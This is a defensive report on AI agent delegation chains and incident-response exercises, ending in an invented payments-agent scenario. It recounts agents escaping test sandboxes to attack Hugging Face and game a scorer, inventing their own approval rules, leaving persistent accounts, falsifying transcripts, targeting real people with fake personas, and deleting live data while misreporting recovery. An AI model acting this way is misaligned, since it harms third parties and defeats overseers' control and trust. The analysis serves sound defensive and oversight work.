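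Mixed teams produced the most worrying results for companies trying to save money. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a powerful model, filled every role, the limit was missing or weaker by the time an agent acted in almost 45% of runs. Even so, these all-Sol hierarchies took unauthorised actions in only 1% of tasks, apparently because the workers held back anyway. That rate rose to 24.9% when Sol was in charge of workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, while all-Nano hierarchies averaged about 9%. A company that tests its best model by itself and then hands the work to cheaper sub-agents could get a misleadingly good result.

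A sub-agent may be unable to tell whether the user authorised its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the parent agent's instruction appears to the sub-agent in place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. In Claude Code's auto mode, software reviews actions in place of the user. It therefore checks a task when the parent delegates it, while the parent's choice can still be distinguished from the user's request, and it can refuse the delegation. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, but this second check only adds a warning.

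Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In one, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule marking each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. The software stores these rules outside the chain and checks every action against them. In the other, a form of scope attenuation, each agent passes a set of rules to the next and may narrow but never widen them.

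Passing the rules down the chain prevented every unauthorised action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The supervisors couldn't predict what the workers would need, so they made the rules too narrow. Checking against the original request let some unauthorised actions through, but it reduced them in every team and blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls.

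This is a problem for scope attenuation when a language model has to guess the scope. It is less of a problem for a ceiling that a person sets in advance, such as a rule that briefing writers can never send email. Companies can also combine a fixed ceiling with a check against the original request. Both experiments support checking against the original, although they used very different tasks.

### Laboratory tasks and company systems

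The 0.4% rate for single agents in *MasDrift* is probably too low for everyday use. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Single agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. A likely reason is that users in *MasDrift* state what they reserve for themselves, while real users often don't. In one of the 286 tasks, the user wants an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but the agent also posts a reply from the user's account.

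More reasoning barely reduced overstepping, from 19.3% of runs at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks prompted a question. Ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so an exercise scenario doesn't need an attacker to be realistic.

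Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Some of those actions would fail in a company that gives its agents access tokens with narrow permissions. But companies run agents for much longer than six actions, on systems with badly labelled data and exceptions built up over years. Many of the models in these experiments are older or cheaper than the best ones now available.

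The researchers also chose the team's structure in advance, while commercial tools may leave that to the agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with prompts that neither required nor prohibited sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A company that changes models could therefore gain or lose delegation chains.

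For these reasons, companies shouldn't use the laboratory percentages as estimates of their own risk. The comparisons between arrangements are more useful, especially where experiments with different models and tasks agree.

### How often people approve

In the main *MasDrift* runs, software automatically approved every request for confirmation. Real users come close to this, approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be requests for a better plan, but they at least show that people read plans before answering.

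Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If each of the sales director's forty sub-agents asked for approval twice, she would get 80 prompts.

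The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own databases were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, whose automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier, much smaller test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

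Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

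Experience reviewing agents' work seems to make people more permissive. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in public software projects, completing 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

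Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because approval of code written by people fell over the same period. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate the two explanations. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt.

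Experienced users may also be moving from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reports that new users let the tool run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well when a mistake develops over several minutes, but it can't stop an email or a payment that goes out at once.

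Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little support to the idea that telling approvers about past incidents will make them more careful.

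People describe their own behaviour somewhat more favourably than it warrants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and another 20.6% said they approved by default, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. A tabletop exercise relies on the same kind of self-description when the facilitator asks an approver what they would do.

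### Clearer prompts and rules set in advance

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps the approver only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to send an auditor a file can look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

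In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better descriptions would help approvers. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each volunteer decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
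| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People did much better with the consequence view than with the short description, mostly because it gave them the facts. Spelling out the consequence appeared to help further, but with only 20 people per version, its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The clearer prompts also took about twice as long to answer. The extra time seems worthwhile for a few important actions, but probably not for hundreds of routine ones.

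The consequence view, the best version, worked no better than the log for violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each. Delegation chains are likely to produce such requests, because what other agents did earlier explains the last action. Approvers may not be able to see those earlier steps. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed said of sub-agents' actions and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that."

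Another possible remedy is for people to make decisions before the prompts start. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

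People who decided on every action approved 40% of the prompts for those seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions, and people approved 46%. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, then approved 67% of the prompts they saw. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

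The 67% partly reflects who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it. But the third group still let through 60% of the unrequested actions when the ones that rules blocked or allowed automatically are included. Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. Calling the airport to confirm a flight was outside the request, but 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed it, presumably because they thought it was useful. Without the airport call, that group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%.

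### One prompt among many

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator reads out a request and asks the approver whether to allow it. Everyone is waiting for the answer, and the approver has reason to suspect the request is harmful, since nobody would stage an exercise around a harmless one. The approver is therefore likely to read every word, ask who started the task and refuse.

People refused the smallest share of bad requests in the study that most resembled an ordinary working day, in which Anthropic hid a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. Testers refused that command 14% of the time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were unsafe, and people given the short description refused 45% of those. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, and people who decided on every action refused 60% of those. The participants and tasks differed too much for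 a strict comparison.

An exercise can still show whether approvers have enough information and the right to say no. For example, a facilitator could show the sales director the actual approval prompt a sub-agent would produce and ask her what the requested action would do. If she can't tell with ten colleagues helping, she won't be able to tell when she is alone and between meetings. A correct answer shows only that she can recognise a bad request when she is looking for one.

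To measure approvers' attention, a company needs to test them during normal work. It could tell them that test prompts will occasionally appear, without giving dates, and then insert a fake dangerous request into the usual queue. As in Anthropic's study, approving it would have no effect on any real system. The company should also record how many prompts the person had already answered that day, because someone who refuses a dangerous request at nine in the morning may still approve one after fifty prompts.

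## Real incidents involving many agents or inherited access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SANS based its nine questions on this break-in. It is probably the best documented incident involving many agents. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts, so a facilitator can follow what responders knew on a given day and what they decided. That month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also targeted real people on the internet. Coding agents at ordinary software companies have also done damage with access they got from their users.

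In these incidents, agents passed on work and access, and people had to decide whether to stop them. This makes the incidents useful for exercises, even though none depended on an agent creating a sub-agent.

### How test agents reached another company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' models to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment without direct internet access, but it could install software from an internal package store. Until early July, many of these environments used the same credential for the store.

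The agents found flaws in the store that let them take control of it and reach the internet. They then found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left in public places, and used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get into its production servers. They copied more credentials, private data and source code from those servers.

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside the package store, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test,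 because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

### Delegation without spawning

OpenAI's test launched the agents by the tens of thousands. Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all of the attackers had started with a task from the test, whereas a sub-agent would probably have started with instructions from its parent. OpenAI does train its models to start sub-agents through an official tool, but the agents on the board had separate tasks and came across one another by accident.

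The agents still built delegation chains. One agent took over the notes of another that had the same task but a smaller remaining budget, and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it, often through other agents that had split up their own assignments.

The agents also invented approval rules, including messages that put an action on hold or vetoed it. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none objected. Another had obtained credentials for an outside cloud service and reasoned that it was free to explore them because the board hadn't prohibited it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The signatures could show which agent sent an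 instruction, but no agent on the board had the authority to give such instructions.

A company's logs could contain a similarly tidy series of approvals that all came from agents. In an exercise, the facilitator can hand out such a log and ask players to find the first approval by a person.

The agents created accounts that outlasted them, though they didn't create other agents. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using keys they found in a part of the package store that anyone could read. Previous agents had left the keys there. A response team that looked only for running agents would have missed the accounts and the keys.

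### The decision to let the test continue

OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a detailed timeline. The table arranges the main points as a facilitator might arrange injects.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Agents in the test were scanning the internal network and exchanging messages through the package store | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
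| 5 July | The store had crashed, and there were signs that somebody had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt store was ready | Removed the shared credential and restarted the tests the next day |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity, which they linked to the test | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |
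| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

Containment took five and a half hours measured from the alert on 19 July, 11 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and 22 days from the first alert. An after-action report should state which starting point it uses, because the shortest figure covers only the last part of the response.

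The decision on 27 June is the one most worth rehearsing. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue, but at that point the activity may have looked like an odd side effect of a hacking test, confined to internal systems. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a response sooner. Players who recognise the story will all vote to stop, so the facilitator should disguise it. For example, the players could learn that the sales director's agents are leaving notes for one another in a shared folder and trying to open systems they don't need. No customer has complained, and stopping the agents would lose two days of work. The players have to decide who may stop the agents and how much evidence that person needs.

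The restart on 7 July was a separate decision. OpenAI had fixed the flaw and removed the shared credential, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the messages between agents mattered. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route. The repairs had closed one route but had not changed what the agents were trying to do. An exercise can rehearse the restart decision by having an engineer report that the fault is fixed, then asking who decides whether the agents may run again.

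OpenAI has since begun to require on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim, and staff had dismissed the alert they did get in June.

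### Responding to somebody else's agents

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents they were. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. In the disclosure, published on 16 July, the company said that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but that it did not know which model they used.

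The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems before it cut their access on 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this. The whole campaign, including time on other systems, lasted about four and a half days.

The agents first used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, and later those of Hugging Face's own services. Hugging Face protected itself by revoking these credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and some were still running after the revocation. One thought its errors came from an overloaded service and decided to wait, while another told the board that a token no longer worked.

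Hugging Face was also lucky. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then, so activity had already fallen sharply when the company locked out the rest. The two and a half days are therefore a poor measure of how well its response worked.

The agents also relayed their traffic through a web application that a customer had hosted on Modal, a cloud service, without requiring a login. Modal's own platform remained secure, but Hugging Face had to contact Modal to get the agents removed from the application. Many companies are more likely to be in that customer's position than in OpenAI's.

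OpenAI had files containing Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The companies connected the two on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. A facilitator could rehearse this by splitting the players into two companies in separate rooms and giving each company half of the evidence. The players would have to decide whom to call before they know who is at fault, and what they may disclose without asking a lawyer.

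### Nineteen actions in a British test

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several online personas to pressure the maintainer. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

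Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs with that model, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were steps in one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They stopped all related tests, including those that had not triggered an alert, and switched off internal access to the most capable models. AISI's staff acted faster than OpenAI's had in June, but they had clearer evidence, since an attack on a real project was visible to the public. Both organisations risked only test results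 by stopping, while a company whose agents serve customers has more to lose.

The agents had open internet access because AISI wanted to measure everything they could do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that according to AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online. The agents didn't inherit anyone's credentials. One agent made its own accounts on a public website and left instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts. As in OpenAI's test, access passed between agents that had no parent agent in common.

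Ending the runs did not close those accounts. AISI had to work with GitHub, the website where the agent had made them, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. In an exercise based on this incident, players can rehearse deciding when to declare the incident over. Before they do, the facilitator can ask for a list of everything the agents created outside the company and who can delete it.

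In its report, AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Mistakes in the task instructions explain part of its behaviour, because in some runs they led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task. But it also went beyond its task in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

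### Coding agents with their users' access

Two well-known incidents at software companies involved a coding agent with more access than its task required. In one case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the outage affected one service in one region, and that it had since required peer review for access to production systems.

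An engineer about to delete a live environment might hesitate or ask a colleague. The access controls did not force the agent to do either, although Amazon may be right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. Companies that require two people for a risky change should check whether the rule still applies when an agent uses an engineer's login. In an exercise, the facilitator could show players the agent's proposed change and ask who the second person would be.

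In the other incident, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

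Lemkin noticed the damage himself, and recovery depended on him doubting what the agent told him about it. Players can practice deciding whether to believe the agent if an inject quotes it as saying that recovery is impossible. Somebody then has to check the backups without relying on the agent, and the company may find that only the agent's owner knows where the backups are.

### What to record about delegation

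Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had far more data than most companies would. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly for AI agents that read the transcripts, often with the help of sub-agents. Some of these agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

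The transcripts also did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests of falsification. A company that relies on an agent's own log should keep a second record that the agent can't change.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a security incident report about an agent should contain. To help find where a breach began, they want investigators to track delegation and trust boundaries, the points where control or data passes between parts of a system that shouldn't automatically trust each other. They also recommend recording how the agents were connected, which messages they exchanged, what they read from and wrote to memory, and the intermediate states of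 sub-agents. An agent may combine tools and sub-agents in a way nobody tested, so the company can't count on recreating the incident later.

For the sales agent and its forty sub-agents, such a record would show which agent created each sub-agent, what work it requested, what access it passed on and what the sub-agent returned. It should also name the originating principal. In the Hugging Face incident, that entry would have been blank for every assignment on the board, because although OpenAI had given the agents their original tasks, no person had asked one agent to give work to another. A blank entry could trigger an alert.

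The law doesn't yet require logs this detailed. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. These rules apply to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months of logs may also be too short to show the early steps of an attack that was prepared slowly.

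The experts warned that detailed incident reports could leak confidential data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Recording a token's identifier instead of the token itself would avoid the worst of these risks. The proposal concentrates on agents that an attacker has compromised, whereas OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues think their description of an agent could also be useful when the agent is the attacker.

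According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log agent misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious cases to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would try to find the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. A company using someone else's model can't investigate how it was trained, but it can establish what task the agent had, what obstacles it met and what access it held.

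### What carries over from the laboratory

OpenAI's test differed from company use in ways that made the incident more likely. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. Some agents had budgets that let them work for days. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

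OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but clear instructions plausibly make a large difference. AISI's agents had no explicit limits on what they could do online.

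Agents can also try to hack during ordinary work, not just in hacking tests. In May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The spreadsheet referred to files on the internet that the agent couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package store to reach them. The attempt failed, and the agent was running without the safeguards OpenAI gives customers. Still, missing files are common in companies. A facilitator could have the sales agent lose access to the contract folder halfway through its forty briefings, then ask participants what else its credentials would let it try.

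The human decisions in these incidents carry over to other companies better than the agents' behaviour does. Any company can let many agents share a credential, leave keys where other agents can read them, or have nobody on call who feels entitled to stop a useful system. These problems don't depend on how capable the model is, although a more capable model will probably find them sooner.

### Incidents that never become public

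The public record depends heavily on what the organisations involved chose to release. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23 published pages with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI later published its 38-page technical report, which includes the embarrassing advice of 27 June.

OpenAI also set the limits of the independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration up to 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they considered whether their report might discourage other companies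 from inviting investigators.

As a result, independent evidence is strongest on the agents' reasoning and weakest on what the staff did. The staff's decisions matter more for a tabletop exercise, and the main source on them is OpenAI's own report.

AI laboratories can search their records for incidents they missed. After four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned its records and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious. AISI began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour after its own incident. A company that deletes its agents' transcripts after a week can't do the same, so it may report in good faith that it has had no incidents even if it has.

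In every case described here, somebody outside the organisation was affected or had already heard about it. Public reports are likely to miss failures with no outside victim, such as an orphaned sub-agent that spends a weekend reading records it was allowed to read. The best material for an exercise on that kind of failure may be a company's own near misses, for example an unexplained computing bill or an agent found still running on Monday morning.

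## A worked exercise on a payments agent and its sub-agents

The following exercise is invented for illustration, including the company, its agents and its payments. The players stop a parent agent early, but some of its sub-agents keep paying suppliers. The players at Ferncliff and Copperleaf never face this problem.

In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a live pilot in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' websites, as Bramwell reports in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, not their tendency to make things up. An agent that can add vendors, approve invoices and release payments holds powers that companies normally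 divide between people. The agent in this exercise can't add vendors and doesn't make anything up, but it pays genuine suppliers a second time for invoices that have already been paid.

### The story

A wholesaler with 320 employees uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's token lasts 60 minutes and allows payments under $5,000 without approval. The finance manager must approve larger payments. The token's lifetime is realistic because it is the default for access tokens from Microsoft's identity service.

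When the company changed its accounting software three months ago, 52 old invoices lost their "paid" marks. They came from four haulage firms, each of which had billed $4,800 a week for 13 weeks.

The agent starts work on a Friday morning, at minute 0. It creates three sub-agents: one to read invoices, one to match them with orders and one to pay them. All three use the parent's token, which expires at minute 60. At minute 20, the paying sub-agent finds the 52 old invoices and creates four more agents, one for each haulage firm, bringing the total to eight. Each new agent receives a fresh 60-minute token, valid until minute 80.

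At minute 25, an alert shows that the agent is working through last quarter's invoices. Its owner stops it, but its sub-agents keep running. At minute 27, each of the four newest sub-agents pays its haulage firm $4,800, then repeats the payment every five minutes. The other three sub-agents make no payments.

Duplicate payments are common enough to make the story believable. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an analysis of $240 billion in company payments, in which $1 of every $48 involved an error. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half the value of the errors. Trustmi counted errors it says it prevented, so it had a reason to find many.

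### How the payments reach $211,200

The four agents pay every five minutes from minute 27 to minute 77. The next payments would be at minute 82, after the tokens have expired.

(77 − 27) ÷ 5 + 1 = 11 payments by each agent

4 agents × 11 payments = 44 payments

44 payments × $4,800 = $211,200

None of the 44 payments needs approval, because the company applies its $5,000 limit to each payment separately. A single payment of $211,200 would need the finance manager's approval.

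Sixteen of the payments, worth $76,800, happen after the parent's token expires at minute 60. A team that knows only about that token will expect the payments to stop 20 minutes before they do.

The blast radius is larger than $211,200. The agents could have made a $4,999 payment every minute. Nothing in the scenario limits the number of payments or prevents a sub-agent from creating another with a fresh token. An agent created at minute 79 could keep paying until minute 139. In practice, the bank account's balance or a ceiling set by the bank would limit the total.

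A company running this exercise should substitute its own payment limit, token lifetime and number of sub-agents, so that the total reflects its own exposure. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), by contrast, tells facilitators not to change the core content of its scenarios.

### Cast and timetable

| Player | Part in the response |
| --- | --- |
| Agent owner | Runs the invoice agent and can stop it |
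| Identity team | Can list and cancel tokens |
| Security operations | Sees the alerts and the logs |
| Finance manager | Runs the payment service and deals with the bank and suppliers |
| Lawyer | Knows the supplier contracts and the insurance policy |
| Chief financial officer | Is the only person who may halt all payments |

The players start with a one-page background sheet that mentions the three original sub-agents but not the four newer ones. The facilitator reveals the newer ones when somebody asks for the right record, or at the second inject if nobody has asked by then.

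| Meeting time | Story time | What happens | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09.00 | | Introduction and background sheet | |
| 09.10 | Minute 25 | Inject 1: the owner has stopped the agent | $0 |
| 09.20 | Minute 34 | Inject 2: payments are still going out | $38,400 |
| 09.30 | Minute 43 | Inject 3: cancelling a token has not helped | $76,800 |
| 09.42 | Minute 48 | Inject 4: a full halt would stop payroll | $96,000 |
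| 09.56 | Minute 63 | Inject 5: somebody wants to declare the incident over | $153,600 |
| 10.06 | Minute 90 | Inject 6: the company wants its money back | $211,200 |
| 10.16 | | Debrief and draft findings, until 10.30 | |

The players may well decide at the third inject to cancel all the right tokens. The scenario still continues as written, because nobody knows whether the cancellation would have worked.

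The scoring list from Synergetic Solutions includes whether somebody kept a timed record of decisions. In this exercise, the facilitator can use that record to work out how much money each decision would have saved. Each round of four payments costs $19,200, so a team that blocks the four tokens at minute 43 has lost four rounds, or $76,800, in the scenario, provided the block works at once.

### Inject 1: the agent is off

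At minute 25, the facilitator tells the team that the owner has stopped the invoice agent and that the screen shows it as stopped. The facilitator then asks what the team has stopped and what could still be running.

The team should be able to list every agent in the chain, with its creator, start time, task and token. Seven of the eight should still be running. Players who rely on the background sheet will find only three.

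A weak answer is, "The agent is off, so now we can find out why it opened those invoices." A strong answer is, "We've stopped one process. It created three agents, and one of those created four more, so we're treating all seven as running until we see each one end."

The first payments are due in two minutes. Few teams could find and stop seven agents that quickly, so the inject mainly tests whether anyone thinks to look for them.

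### Inject 2: eight payments after the stop

"It is minute 34. The bank has sent notices of eight payments of $4,800, all made after the agent stopped." The facilitator asks who is making the payments and who authorised them.

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) lists the evidence a team needs for this: the permissions in force at the time, the decision that allowed the action, the version of the policy behind that decision, and any human approval. Goli, an engineer at Capital One, wants software outside the model to make and record these decisions. For these eight payments, the record should identify the four newest agents and the rule on payments under $5,000, and show that no human approved them.

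A strong answer is "Four agents that we didn't know about are making these payments. The system allows the payments because they're under the limit, but finance asked for this week's invoices, and nobody authorised paying last quarter's again." A weak answer is "Those must be payments the agent sent before we stopped it." That is a reasonable first guess, but the payment service's log would disprove it.

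If the log shows only "invoice agent" beside all eight payments, the team can't give that answer. It should say it can't tell which agents are paying and record this as a finding.

### Inject 3: the wrong token

"It is minute 43. The identity team cancelled the invoice agent's token at minute 40, and its console showed the cancellation as successful. Four more payments went out at minute 42." The facilitator asks when the remaining agents will lose the ability to pay and how the team will know.

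The best evidence is a log entry from the payment service showing that it refused a payment. The team also needs a list of every token in the chain and its expiry time. The finance manager should know whether the payment service checks each token with the system that issued it.

A success message from the console is weak evidence that a token no longer works. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel such tokens. A server following it returns the same success code for a token it has just cancelled and for one that was never valid, so even a mistyped token produces a success message. Whether cancelling one token also cancels related ones depends on the server's policy. Some tokens are self-contained, so a service can accept them without contacting the issuer and may keep accepting them after they are cancelled.

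Revoking access can be even harder in long chains of agents. Some systems let an agent narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds no clear, immediate way to send a revocation down the chain in these systems.

A weak answer is "The console shows it's revoked, so the payments should stop any moment." A strong answer is "We cancelled the parent's token, but these four agents have their own, which stay valid until minute 80. We're cancelling those, and finance is blocking them at the payment service. We'll consider this finished when we see a payment refused."

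### Inject 4: payroll goes through the same service

"At minute 48, the chief financial officer is ready to halt all payments. The payroll manager calls to say that this month's wages for 320 people go through the same service and must reach the bank by minute 60. If the wages miss the deadline, staff won't be paid until Monday." The facilitator asks whether to halt everything, and who decides.

The team should have a list of the payments due in the next hour, with the bank's deadlines, and a document that states who may order a halt. It should also know whether the payment service can block a single token or a single supplier.

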